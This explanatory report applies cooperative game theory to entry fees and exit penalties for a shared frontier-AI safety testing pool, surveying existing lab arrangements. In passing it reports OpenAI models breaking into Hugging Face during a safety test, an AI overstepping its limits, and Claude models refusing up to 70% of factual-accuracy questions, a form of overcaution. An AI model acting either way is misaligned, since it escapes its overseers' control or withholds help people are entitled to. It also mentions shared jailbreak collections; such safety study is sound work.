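# Entry fees and exit penalties for shared AI safety testing: can they keep frontier labs in the pool?

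## The idea of charging labs to join and leave a testing pool

In a testing pool, several frontier labs (the companies that develop the most capable AI models) would share the cost of the computers, secure facilities, staff and test material they use to check their models for dangerous behaviour. One party, the host, would own and run the facility. Labs could join late or leave early, and this would change what the other members pay and what they get. Three payments could address this: an entry fee from a lab that joins an existing pool, an exit penalty from a lab that leaves, and compensation for remaining members who end up worse off.

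The method for setting entry fees and exit penalties comes from cooperative game theory, the branch of mathematics that studies which groups form and how they divide their gains. Researchers linked to Télécom SudParis, a French engineering school, developed it for telecom networks between 2022 and 2026. No published work appears to apply it to AI labs, so any use of it here to describe labs is an extension of the telecom results. The dollar figures for labs in the worked examples are invented.

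### What labs test, and what they could share

Before releasing a model, a lab tries to determine how much it could help an attacker and whether it is aligned, meaning that it acts as its developers intend. Anthropic assessed Claude Fable 5.1 for biological risk, cyber capabilities, the automation of AI research, and alignment. METR, an outside testing group, also examined the model, and its findings on AI research agreed with Anthropic's. Some tests are meant to show whether a model has crossed a threshold. For Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic distinguished a lower threshold, help in making known chemical and biological weapons, from a higher one, help in making new ones. It judged that the model had reached only the lower threshold, though this was less clear than for earlier models.

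A tester gives the model a series of tasks, repeats each one because results vary, and scores the outcomes. Hard tasks take long runs, and some evaluations now need hundreds of millions of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes), according to *Optimal stopping*, a post by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a comparison of 211 software tasks and 78 cyber tasks, AISI also found that the time a human needs for a task is a useful guide to how much computing an AI agent needs before it first succeeds. A tester with a small budget can therefore miss a dangerous skill.

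Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists joint testing, pooled computing and the exchange of incident reports among the things labs could do together. Secure computing is perhaps the clearest candidate for sharing. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test, Axios reported in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026). OpenAI later acknowledged in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that developing and testing models internally grows riskier as they become more capable. A facility that can contain such a model during testing is expensive to build and may sit idle between releases if only one lab uses it.

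METR has already run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. Labs could share incident data too. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes failures that the company's pre-release tests missed and that it then turned into new tests. Another lab could use those tests without first experiencing the failures itself.

However, *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) warns that sharing an evaluation method can give a rival a clear target for improvement or reveal techniques for drawing out a model's full abilities. It finds less risk in sharing evaluation infrastructure, the systems around the tests, although building it can expose details of what each partner already has. The paper is about rival states, but the distinction seems to apply to rival companies too, which favours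 a pool that shares infrastructure freely and test content more carefully.

### Why sharing saves money and why a lab might still leave

A pool saves money on whatever its members can buy once and use many times. Chris Canal, who runs the testing company EquiStamp, told Axios that a responsible version of one hard cybersecurity test would require buying unpublished software flaws, at $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten flaws at the higher price would cost five labs $5 million if each bought its own set, and $1 million if they bought one set together. (The saving is a little less than it looks, because a flaw that five labs use has more chances to leak.)

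The cost of running the tests, by contrast, rises with every new model, because each needs its own runs, whoever owns the machines. *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026) reports that one public leaderboard spent about $40,000 on 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, or just under $2 a run. Better software may also reduce this cost without a pool. In trials on public benchmarks, a tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough saved AISI between 57% and 97% of planned runs.

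The sums are not large for a frontier lab either. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk published by the research group FAR.AI, put the cost of thorough and timely evaluation at perhaps millions of dollars a year. Saving part of that is a weak reason for a company valued at many billions to stay in the pool. Access to scarce testers, secure space and testing time before a launch may matter more to its decision. Some testers told Axios that they now get days with a model instead of weeks.

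The same scarcity gives a lab reasons to leave. It may not want to wait for a slot in a shared facility while a competitor launches, it may have a better use for its engineers, or it may decide that the pool exposes too much. Outside testing of unreleased models depends largely on the labs' consent, which they can withhold. Anthropic did so when it kept a new model out of British pre-release testing, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*. If a lab left a pool with shared costs, the remaining members would have to cover its share.

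### The vocabulary of cooperative games

Suppose a testing facility costs $6 million a year however many labs use it. Testing there is worth $10 million a year to lab A and $8 million to lab B. The host has no models to test and gets no direct benefit. All figures below are in millions of dollars a year.

The *characteristic function* assigns each possible group of players the total value it can secure by itself. The host and lab A secure 10 − 6 = 4, the host and lab B secure 8 − 6 = 2, and all three secure 18 − 6 = 12. The host alone secures nothing. Any group without the host also secures nothing, so game theorists call the host a veto player.

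Value is *transferable* when players can pass it to one another as money. Lab B can pay the host 5 out of its benefit of 8 and keep 3. Without such payments the host would have no reason to take part.

A division of the 12 is in the *core* if no group could do better on its own. Giving 5 to the host, 4 to lab A and 3 to lab B is in the core. Giving them 1, 2 and 9 is not, because the host and lab A would get 3 together and could make 4 without lab B.

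The *Shapley value* is a single division that gives each player the average of what that player adds over all possible orders of joining. Three players can join in six orders. Lab A adds 4 in the one order where it joins second, after the host, 10 in each of the two orders where it joins last, and nothing in the three orders where it joins before the host. Its average is (4 + 10 + 10) / 6 = 4. The same calculation gives the host 5 and lab B 3.

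The *nucleolus* is a different division, designed to protect the group with the most cause for complaint. A group's margin is what its members receive minus what they could secure by themselves. The nucleolus makes the smallest margin across all groups as large as possible, then the next smallest, and so on. Here it gives each player 4. Each player could secure nothing alone and so has a margin of 4, and any other division of the 12 would give at least one player less.

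A game is *convex* if a player adds at least as much to a large group as to a smaller one within it. Lab A adds 4 to the host alone and 10 to the host and lab B together, because lab B's benefit has already covered the fixed cost. Convexity is useful to a designer because the Shapley value of a convex game is always in the core, so the core is never empty.

The analysis so far leaves out each player's *outside option*, which is what it could earn by leaving the pool or never joining. If lab A can get 5 by putting the same money and staff into another project, it will leave a pool that pays it 4, even though that payment lies in the core. Its departure cuts the pool's value from 12 to 2. Lab A gains 1, while the host and lab B together lose 6 of their 8.

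Lab A would also stay if the others raised its share from 4 to 5, which they could easily do. Renegotiating shares is therefore a simple alternative to a penalty. The advantage of a penalty is that the members can agree on it before anyone knows who will want to leave.

### Where the fees come from

The telecom papers began with a stalemate over edge computing, the placing of servers close to users, such as at mobile phone masts. The network owner controls the sites and would have to pay for the equipment, but the revenue would go mostly to the companies that run services on it, such as video platforms and car makers. *Coalitional Game-Theoretical Approach to Coinvestment with Application to Edge Computing* (Patanè, Kiedanski and colleagues, 2022) models the owner and the service providers investing together. The group chooses the amount of computing capacity that maximises the providers'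 revenue over the whole period, less the cost of the equipment, and then divides the result.

Patanè and colleagues proved that this game is convex and that the Shapley value gives half of the total to the network owner and half to the providers together. The proof depends on cost rising in strict proportion to capacity, so that each provider adds the same amount whoever else has joined. Without the fixed cost of 6, the total in the example above would be 18 and the host would receive 9. With it, the total is 12 and the host receives 5, so a designer should not apply the half-and-half rule to a testing facility with large fixed costs.

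The 2022 model assumed that membership was fixed for the whole investment and that everybody knew future demand. *Co-Investment under Revenue Uncertainty Based on Stochastic Coalitional Game Theory* (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, 2025) kept the fixed membership but dropped the assumption of known demand. It gave a lower bound on the probability that no subgroup would do better by itself. In the simulations, the bound reached 1 when the providers were of similar size but could fall to an uninformative level when revenues varied widely.

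*Co-Investment with Dynamic Participation under Unforeseeable Opportunity Costs*, a companion paper from the same month (Sakr, Araldo and colleagues, October 2025), introduced joining and leaving. It divides the investment into periods. At the start of each period, the players learn their outside options, which they could not have known earlier, and membership and capacity can change. A regulator with no stake in the project sets entry fees and exit penalties, and the proceeds must exactly cover the compensation to those who stay. The paper simulated one network operator and five service providers over five years. Open membership earned more than fixed membership when outside options were high, but a fixed group that could adjust its capacity did better when they were low. A revised version followed in 2026.

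Two later papers from the same circle of researchers bear on AI more directly. *From Individual to Shared Ownership* (Yu, Araldo and colleagues, 2026) studied three data centre operators that invest in a shared solar plant, the nearest published case to companies that run AI computing. With a government subsidy, the three gained $30.113 million together and $30.102 million separately, a difference of about $11,000 over twenty years. Sharing added so little because, although the operators' demand peaked at different times, one operator's peaks only weakly offset another's troughs. Labs that all want the testing facility in the same weeks before a launch would offset each other even less.

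*Dynamic Coalition Formation Under Capacity Constraints* (Patanè, 2026) examines the case where the equipment is already in place and its capacity is fixed. When the operator is in the group, a provider adds the same or less value to a larger group than to a smaller one, because providers compete for the same machines. A provider with a guaranteed minimum allocation can even reduce the group's total value. A new lab therefore helps pay for capacity if it joins while the pool is still deciding how much to build, but lengthens the queue if it joins when the facility is already full.

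### From telecom networks to AI labs

| Telecom models | Testing pool | How well the match holds |
|---|---|---|
| Network operator, sole owner of the sites | Host | Only in part: a large lab can build a facility of its own |
| Service providers | Frontier labs | Labs compete head-on; a video platform and a car maker do not |
| Computing capacity at the sites | Secure computers, testers, test sets | Good for computers, looser for people and test material |
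| Requests from users | Models awaiting tests | Fewer and larger jobs, bunched before launches |
| Revenue from users | Benefit of testing | Weak |
| Regulator that sets the fees | No counterpart yet | Open |

The model can account for a lab's ability to test in-house by including it in the lab's outside option, which is higher for labs with good facilities. Direct competition between labs is harder to model. A characteristic function gives a group the same value whatever the players outside it do, but a lab may value its own test results less if a rival has them too.

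The weakest match is between revenue and the benefit of testing. A service provider collects revenue in dollars and keeps whatever it does not share with the group. A lab that tests well benefits too, for example through a lower chance of a costly incident, but much of the benefit goes to people outside the pool. Miriam Vogel, head of EqualAI, told Axios that most people encounter AI through banks, social media platforms and other companies that deploy it without building it.

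An exit penalty that fully repays the other members can fail to stop a harmful departure, because it leaves out harm to the public. Suppose lab A's outside option were worth 11 instead of 5. By leaving, lab A would gain 7 and the other members would lose 6, so the labs as a group would be 1 better off. If weaker testing also did 3 of harm to the public, everyone taken together would be 2 worse off. Lab A would still leave, because it would be 1 better off even after paying a penalty of 6.

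A lab that leaves also keeps some of the pool's benefits. If shared testing prevents an accident that would have turned customers or legislators against AI, a lab outside the pool benefits as much as a member does. Felstead cites earlier work that treats the race to the bottom on safety as a collective action problem, in which all would be better off cooperating but each believes it gains by defecting. Public money could compensate members for some of the benefit that goes to outsiders. In the solar case of Yu and colleagues, the operators built slightly less capacity together than they would have built apart, but with a subsidy for the power they used themselves, they built 4.7% more than they would have apart.

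With the original figures, lab A receives $4 million in the pool and could have $5 million outside, so it leaves if the exit penalty is less than $1 million. With a penalty of $0.5 million, lab A still leaves, and the money goes to the host and lab B. A penalty of $2 million keeps lab A in. Sakr and colleagues set the penalty as a fraction of what the leaver gains by going, and they state that the size of the fraction does not change who enters or leaves. In the example, lab A gains $1 million by leaving, so such a penalty could raise at most $1 million towards a loss of $6 million. The question for a testing pool is whether an exit charge would change a lab's decision to leave or only determine who bears the cost after it has left.

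## What frontier labs share today and on what terms

As of December 2026, frontier labs publish common safety standards that anyone can use, exchange threat information within a smaller group, and let outsiders test their models under separate agreements. No publicly known arrangement gives several labs joint ownership of computers for safety testing, and none has a published exit penalty.

| Arrangement | Who takes part | What they share | Who pays | Cost of leaving |
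|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier Model Forum | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI | Standards, threat information, some test material | Members, through dues | No published terms; members promise three years' funding |
| AI Safety Fund | The forum's four founders and several donors | Grants for safety research | The same companies and donors | No published terms |
| Mutual testing, 2025 | OpenAI, Anthropic | Results of tests on each other's models | Each company, for its own tests | None: a single exercise |
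| METR pilot, 2026 | Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI | One outside testing team | METR, mostly from donations | None known |
| US government testing | Labs that volunteer | Early access to models | Government and labs | None: participation is voluntary |
| White House Accord, 2026 | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, SpaceX | Promises on controls and audits | Each company, for its own auditor | No legal penalty |
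| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI, Anthropic | Standards for tests, incident reports and auditors | Not settled | No published terms |

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry non-profit that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the nearest thing labs have to a standing pool. Its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025) also lists Amazon and Meta on the board.

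The Frontier Model Forum's *Membership* page requires a candidate company to show that it can develop or deploy frontier models at scale, publish its guidelines for handling their risks, prove that its safety reviews can delay or stop a release, and commit to funding the forum's safety work for at least three years. The forum's *Our mission* page defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model that outperforms every model that has been widely used for at least a year, so a company that builds only specialised models cannot join.

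The forum does not publish what each member pays, but equal dues of $500,000 a year seem likely. Its tax return for July 2023 to June 2024, which the data site Siviq reproduces, records $2 million in membership dues. Revenue in the following year was $3 million. Four members at first and six later would produce exactly these totals at $500,000 each. The return also shows that the forum was still owed $500,000 in June 2024.

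If so, the three-year commitment totals $1.5 million. A company that left after one year would still owe $1 million, if the forum could enforce the commitment. This would act as an exit penalty, but it would shrink each year and would not depend on what the other members lost. The forum publishes no withdrawal terms, so it is unclear whether a company that left early would have to pay anything.

Members of the Frontier Model Forum share information under a voluntary agreement of March 2025. The agreement, described on the forum's *FMF Information Sharing* page, covers weaknesses in models, attempts to break into or manipulate them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. By February 2026 the members had exchanged collections of jailbreaks (techniques for getting round a model's safeguards) and improved safety protocols, according to the forum's *Progress Update*. The forum had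 also used the agreement to develop evaluation datasets, some of which it considers too sensitive to release publicly.

Access to this material is probably the main thing a company would lose by leaving. The forum plans to try sharing with companies outside its membership, starting with other frontier labs. That would spread warnings further, which is good for safety, but it would also make membership less valuable, so companies would lose less by leaving.

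Published standards give the forum even less hold over its members. One recent example is a scheme for rating jailbreaks that could help cyberattackers. An assessor scores what a jailbreak lets a model do, how wide a range of abilities it unlocks, how easy it is to use and how easy it is to discover. The scheme is open for public comment until 21 December 2026, and any company can adopt it. A former member would lose its say in the next version but could go on using this one. (The Frontier Model Forum's *Introducing the FMF Jailbreak Rating Framework for Frontier Cyber Threats* quotes executives from five member companies and not from Meta, which does not show that Meta has left.)

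The members also control the forum, because each voting member appoints one director. In 2024 the forum promised on its *Our mission* page to create a global advisory board with people from universities and civil society. By September 2026 the page mentioned only the board of company representatives.

### The AI Safety Fund

The forum manages the $12 million AI Safety Fund, which pays for outside research. Its money came from the forum's four founding companies and from donors such as Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The fund gave $4 million to 12 recipients in its first round and more than $5.2 million to 11 recipients in November 2025.

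One grant helped fund the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of 322 questions that checks whether a model can give practical help with virus research. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, developed the test, and safety teams, regulators and academic researchers can use it. Amazon and Meta, which are not among the fund's listed supporters, can use the test that four of their competitors helped pay for.

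The fund's first manager, the Meridian Institute, announced in June 2025 that it was closing down, and the forum took over. A fund can survive such a change because money is easy to move. A secure testing facility would be harder to move because of its equipment and trained staff, so its host would have more power over the members.

### Testing by competitors, outsiders and government

Test results are more sensitive than standards because they can show a competitor where a model is weak. The forum's March 2025 guidance on biological testing separates results that labs should publish from those they should show only to trusted experts or keep private.

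OpenAI and Anthropic nevertheless tested each other's publicly available models in the summer of 2025 and published the results that August. Each company ran its own safety tests, and both relaxed some safeguards that would have interfered with the testing. Anthropic found GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more willing than its own models to help with harmful requests. OpenAI found that Claude models refused up to 70% of the questions in a test of factual accuracy, whereas its own reasoning models answered more often and made more mistakes. The companies exchanged access and findings without a common budget or facility. Such a swap needs no entry fee because each side gives the other access in return. Swaps become harder to organise as more companies join, because two companies need two sets of tests, but six companies that all test one another need thirty.

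METR's pilot risk assessments in 2026 avoided this problem by using one outside team for several companies. METR is a non-profit funded mostly by donations, so the companies shared its expertise without dividing a bill. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from more than 100 researchers and leaders of organisations, cites METR's May 2026 report as an early use of AEF-1, a standard set of terms for outside evaluations. Common terms could let labs and testers avoid negotiating a new contract for each evaluation, which would help a pool even if it owned no equipment.

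Most outside testing still involves one lab and one tester. OpenAI describes three forms it has used since GPT-4: independent evaluations of dangerous capabilities, reviews of the company's own methods, and trials in which experts use the model on real tasks from their field. A technical report by the Frontier Model Forum (2025) treats outside assessments as an optional addition to companies' own assessments of a model's capabilities and safeguards. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) offers design recommendations meant to make outside tests more consistent.

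Government testing in the United States is voluntary too. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed testing agreements with the Commerce Department office now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. An executive order of June 2026 set up a framework under which the government can examine the national security risks of advanced models for up to a month before release, the Associated Press reported in Newsday. Earlier drafts asked for 90 days, according to Washington Technology's *Trump signs AI executive order after postponement last month* (2026), and the final order also encourages labs to give some operators of critical infrastructure early access.

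The framework was still confidential on 9 September, when a coalition letter published by the advocacy group ARI (2026) asked the president to release it. While its terms remain secret, other companies and the public cannot tell what a participating lab has agreed to or whether it would lose anything by pulling out.

A lab can also keep a single model out of testing, as Anthropic did with British pre-release testing. A lab in a testing pool could remain a dues-paying member while sending its riskiest model elsewhere. An exit penalty that applied only to formal departure would not cover this, so the contract would have to specify which models a member must submit.

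### Computing for tests

The forum's tax return is the clearest evidence that its members own no testing equipment through it. In June 2024 the forum had about $1 million in assets, which included cash and savings, money it was owed, intangible assets and $3,281 of other items, but no buildings or machines. It spent $24,634 on information technology that year, and its later annual report lists no shared computing among its activities.

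Some labs depend on one another for computing. Anthropic, for example, rents it from Amazon and Google, which are also members of the forum. But these are sales between two companies, each with its own price and contract, and they don't create a facility whose costs several labs must divide.

No shared facility of this kind exists, so a designer would have to estimate, at least at first, how much time labs would book and what they would pay for it.

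### The White House Accord and the planned authority

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the Trump administration's name for all AI). Mascellino (2026) reported in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that they promised internal controls, audits and board oversight. According to Kanchwala's *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, the Accord creates no legally binding rules. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) read its terms as an instruction to press ahead, sound optimistic and self-police.

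Reuters reported on 3 December, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that the companies have since agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, on 31 January 2027, so the companies must choose auditors before they know the standards those auditors may have to apply. Each company hires its own, so nothing is pooled, and all six may be competing for the same few qualified people in the same weeks.

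The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be a more lasting arrangement. It grew out of a July essay by Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, that proposed a body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the organisation through which US brokerage firms regulate themselves. OpenAI confirmed in September that it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google. The three companies hope to launch the authority by the end of 2026 or in early 2027, without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*.

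*Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but that a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the administration. The planned authority would set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and it would certify outside auditors. Its enforcement powers remain undecided. The companies have not published membership rules, dues or withdrawal terms.

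The comparison with FINRA is weakest when a member wants to leave. US law requires most brokers that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, so a firm that resigns must generally give up that business. A lab that resigned from a purely private authority could go on selling its models. It could also join a group whose terms it preferred. SiliconANGLE's *Tech industry leaders join to form Open Secure AI Alliance* (2026) reports that technology firms launched another group, the Open Secure AI Alliance, in July 2026.

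### The dispute over the authority

Supporters argue that serious testing needs more money, people and computing than outside testers now have. Hassabis called for an organisation that would test the most powerful systems before release. He wrote that it should have substantial funding, mostly from industry, to attract skilled staff and pay for computing, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body* reports that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, also called on companies to coordinate their testing and auditing.

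The organisation in Hassabis's essay would be a testing pool, or something very close to one, but the authority that the three companies are reportedly planning may not be. A body that writes standards and certifies auditors could leave every lab to test on its own machines, and its costs would be mostly salaries. Entry fees and exit penalties would then matter much less, because there would be no shared facility to sit underused when a member left.

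Meta's head, Mark Zuckerberg, advised President Trump against the standards body, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, called the predictions of AI disaster behind the push for oversight irresponsible and unscientific, but his reported remarks did not address the new body. Both companies signed the White House Accord later that month, so they do not reject every common commitment. However, the Accord lets each signatory choose its own auditor, while a standards body could give competitors a say in what the auditor checks.

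Smaller developers have a different worry. Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the leading American labs of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. Gomez accepted that AI needs guardrails but objected to who would write them and who could take part. The founders could set technical requirements that only the largest labs can meet, or give their own models priority with certified auditors. Customers might then avoid a developer that lacked the authority's approval.

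An entry fee could have the same effect. Suppose a new member had to pay $2 million towards a facility that the founders had already built. The fee might be a fair share of past costs, but it would be a much heavier burden for a small developer than for Google. The developer also couldn't tell whether the fee was a fair share or a barrier unless the founders published the costs and the formula. Fees based on use would be easier for small developers to afford, but the founders would bear more of the risk that the facility goes unused. Antitrust authorities may also take an interest in which type of fee the founders choose.

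Other critics doubt that companies should police themselves at all, so for them admitting more companies would not solve the problem. Stan reported that Bill Gates said self-regulation is not enough for AI, and that Nick Clegg, a former Meta executive, also criticised it.

### What evaluators want

The AI Evaluator Forum's letter, whose signatories include the AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, sets conditions for testers who work inside a lab. The signatories want every frontier lab to admit several evaluation organisations that no frontier lab owns or governs. They say evaluators should have no other significant business with the labs, and their pay should not depend on what they find. They also want evaluators to be free to publish, subject only to a time-limited check for sensitive material.

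A pool would fail the ownership condition if it employed its own testers under a board of member companies. The members could avoid this by jointly owning the computers and secure rooms and leaving the tests to independent organisations. The host would then act more like a landlord, which would also fit the telecom model better.

The signatories also want the same access to a lab's systems, data and physical spaces as its own highly privileged staff. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise extends outside assessment to companies' safety and security practices. Testing a model at a shared facility cannot show how a lab supervises its staff or responds to an incident. Evaluators would have to visit each company to assess that, and a pool would save little on those visits.

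Another condition in the letter is protection against retaliation, including funding that continues when an evaluator reaches unwelcome conclusions. Exit charges could help meet this condition, a purpose the telecom papers do not consider. If a lab could leave a pool and withdraw its funding right after a bad result, the testers would have a reason to go easy on their largest contributors. A multi-year commitment or an exit penalty would protect the testers' budget even if the lab left, as long as the money went to them.

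### Whether companies act on outside findings

A pool that keeps all its members may still achieve little if they ignore its results. *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, a November 2026 study from Harvard's Belfer Center, looked for public evidence of how companies respond to outside tests. The researchers collected 449 evaluation reports published between March 2023 and August 2026 and extracted 1,120 findings about frontier models. They classified 211 of these as adverse findings that concerned an identifiable model or developer and might indicate a credible safety hazard under the labs' own safety frameworks.

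Of the 179 findings that met the study's criteria for significant risk, 154 (86%) had no specific and proportionate response on the public record. A response counted only if the company documented a particular measure, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard, and credited the finding for it. The study found some effect on government policy for 40 of the 211 adverse findings, and binding action in only one case.

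The 86% may include problems that labs fixed quietly, because the study would count a quiet fix as no response. A lab might stay quiet to avoid helping attackers or because it had already found the problem itself. (Stephen Casper, a co-author of the study, also signed the evaluators' letter.) Outsiders cannot distinguish a quiet fix from no fix, and neither could the other members of a pool unless its rules required a report.

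The Belfer researchers compared AI evaluators with oversight bodies in food, drugs, energy, transport and finance, and recommended formal procedures for responding to findings and checking fixes. A testing pool could write such duties into its membership contract, for example by giving a lab 30 days to answer a serious finding and letting the testers examine the fix. This would make the tests more useful to the public, but it would also make membership more demanding. An exit penalty large enough to keep a lab from leaving when it only pays dues might be too small when it must also delay a release.

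## Working out what the pool is worth and how to divide it

To decide how large an exit penalty should be, the members of a testing pool need to know what the pool is worth with and without each of them. Suppose a host, H, owns a secure testing facility that costs 60 to run (all figures for invented pools are in millions of dollars a year). Shared testing there is worth 60 to lab A, 50 to lab B and 40 to lab C. H has no models to test, and the labs cannot use the facility without H.

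A group's value is the combined benefit to its labs minus the cost of the facility. If the cost is higher than the benefit, the group does not run the facility and its value is zero.

| Group | Benefit minus cost | Value |
|---|---|---|
| H, A, B | 110 − 60 | 50 |
| H, A, C | 100 − 60 | 40 |
| H, B, C | 90 − 60 | 30 |
| H, A, B, C | 150 − 60 | 90 |
| Any other group | | 0 |

No single lab gets enough from the facility to justify running it, but any two labs do.

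### The Shapley value step by step

Four players can join in 24 different orders. Lab A's Shapley value is the average of what it adds across all of them.

| Players already in when lab A joins | Value before | Value after | Lab A adds | Number of orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| H, B | 0 | 50 | 50 | 2 |
| H, C | 0 | 40 | 40 | 2 |
| H, B, C | 30 | 90 | 60 | 6 |
| Any group without H | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 |

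The average is (2 × 50 + 2 × 40 + 6 × 60) / 24 = 22.5. The same steps give lab B (2 × 50 + 2 × 30 + 6 × 50) / 24 = 19.17 and lab C (2 × 40 + 2 × 30 + 6 × 40) / 24 = 15.83. H adds 50, 40 or 30 when it joins two labs and 90 when it joins all three, so it gets (2 × 50 + 2 × 40 + 2 × 30 + 6 × 90) / 24 = 32.5. The four shares add up to 90.

In general, if s of the n players have already joined, the weight on what the next player adds is s!(n − s − 1)!/n!, where s! means s × (s − 1) × … × 1. For lab A joining H and B, this is 2! × 1!/4! = 2/24, or 2 of the 24 orders.

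Each lab pays its benefit minus its share, the rule Patanè and colleagues use for the telecom investors. Lab A pays 60 − 22.5 = 37.5, lab B pays 30.83 and lab C pays 24.17. The total of 92.5 covers the 60 for the facility and leaves 32.5 for H.

In their paper on joining and leaving, Sakr and colleagues chose the Shapley value because it is the only division that meets four conditions: it divides the whole total, gives equal shares to players who add equal amounts, gives nothing to a player who adds nothing, and gives a player in two separate projects the sum of its shares in each. Patanè and colleagues rejected equal shares because some players contribute more than others, and shares based on the number of user requests because some requests earn more than others. A testing pool that charged per test run would have a similar problem, since a test that stops a disastrous release is worth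 far more than a routine one.

### How much the core leaves open

The Shapley value is in the core. H, A and B receive 74.17 between them and could make 50 without lab C. H, A and C receive 70.83 and could make 40 without B, and H, B and C receive 67.5 and could make 30 without A. No other group short of the full pool could make anything by itself.

However, the core contains many other divisions. In this example a division is in the core if nobody's share is negative and no lab gets more than it adds to the full group, which is 60 for lab A, 50 for lab B and 40 for lab C. All of these qualify:

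| Division | H | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 32.5 | 22.5 | 19.17 | 15.83 |
| Nucleolus | 23.33 | 23.33 | 23.33 | 20 |
| Labs split the cost equally, H gets nothing extra | 0 | 40 | 30 | 20 |
| H takes everything | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The core therefore does little to determine what the labs should pay the host. Under the Shapley value, H receives 32.5 on top of its costs because nobody can do without it. A company that owned a unique site might insist on that much. A non-profit host, or one that the labs owned together, could agree to charge only its costs, and the pool would be just as stable by the core's standard.

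The Shapley value is in the core because the game is convex. For example, lab A adds nothing to H alone, 50 to H and B, and 60 to H, B and C.

### When the facility is full

Convexity can fail when labs compete for limited space. Suppose the facility is already built and paid for, and has a fixed number of testing slots. The three labs are now identical. H is worth 50 with one lab, 80 with two and 90 with all three, because each new lab takes slots that the others would have used.

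A lab adds 50 if only H is in the pool when it joins, 30 if one other lab is also there, and 10 if it joins last. Its Shapley value is (2 × 50 + 4 × 30 + 6 × 10) / 24 = 11.67, and H gets the 55 left after the three labs' shares. Each lab receives more than the 10 it adds to the full group. H and two labs together receive 78.33 but could make 80 without the third lab, so they would gain 1.67 by excluding it.

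The core here contains every division that gives each lab between 0 and 10, which leaves H with at least 60 of the 90. The nucleolus gives 5 to each lab and 75 to H. The members could instead keep the Shapley value and write into the contract that H may not exclude a lab that pays its share. That would protect the third lab, but H and the other two labs would still get less than they could by excluding it, so they would prefer to break that term.

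Patanè proves that the value a newcomer adds to such a facility never rises as membership grows. A newcomer adds what it earns from the capacity it uses, minus what the others lose by giving up that capacity, and this loss is larger when there are more members. The proof assumes that each extra unit of capacity is worth less to a provider than the one before, which seems reasonable for testing time too.

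Guaranteed capacity makes the problem worse. In Patanè's three-year simulation, a self-driving service had a contractual right to about 48% of the computing capacity. With all five services always in the group, its Shapley value was negative, at −45,844 units, because it displaced services that would have used the capacity better. Under a rule that reset membership every day, it took part on only 20% of days and received 16,426 units. A lab that demanded a large reserved block of testing time before every launch could impose the same kind of loss on a pool. (A negative Shapley value does not itself oblige anyone to pay. As Patanè notes, that would take a contract.)

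Choosing members daily raised total value by a median of 13.3% over 30 simulations, compared with keeping everyone in. With a fifth less capacity, the gain rose to 35.3%. With twice the capacity, it became a loss of 3.7%, because the rule still excluded services when there was room for them. Reversing the order in which the rule updated membership turned the gain into a loss of about 31%. A pool should be wary of copying such a rule, and if it has ample space, it should probably admit everyone.

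These results conflict with Sakr and colleagues' claim that the game in each period is convex under their scheme of entry fees and exit penalties. They base the claim on a lemma from an earlier paper, which dealt with a fixed group that buys all its capacity at the start. In the newer scheme, a group inherits capacity from the previous period and can buy more at full price or sell the surplus at a discount.

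A small example shows why the lemma may not carry over. Suppose H owns one testing room, which it could sell for 6, and a second room would cost 10. Each of two labs would gain 8 from having a room. The first lab to join adds 2, because H earns 8 from the room instead of 6. The second adds nothing, because a room for it would cost 10 and bring in only 8. Added value falls from 2 to 0, so the game is not convex, even though the costs have the form that Sakr and colleagues allow.

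The scheme can still work despite this mistake. If a group without the host is worth nothing and adding members never reduces the total, the core always contains the division that gives everything to the host. Sakr and colleagues' algorithm also checks that its chosen division is in the core before accepting a group. A designer who skipped that check, relying on the paper's claim that the game is convex, could end up with shares that encourage members to push someone out.

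Outside testers already compete for capacity. Axios reported that they often share a single connection to a model and hit its usage cap before they finish. Some evaluators want to test models during training as well as before release. This would increase the total demand for a facility but might spread it more evenly over the year.

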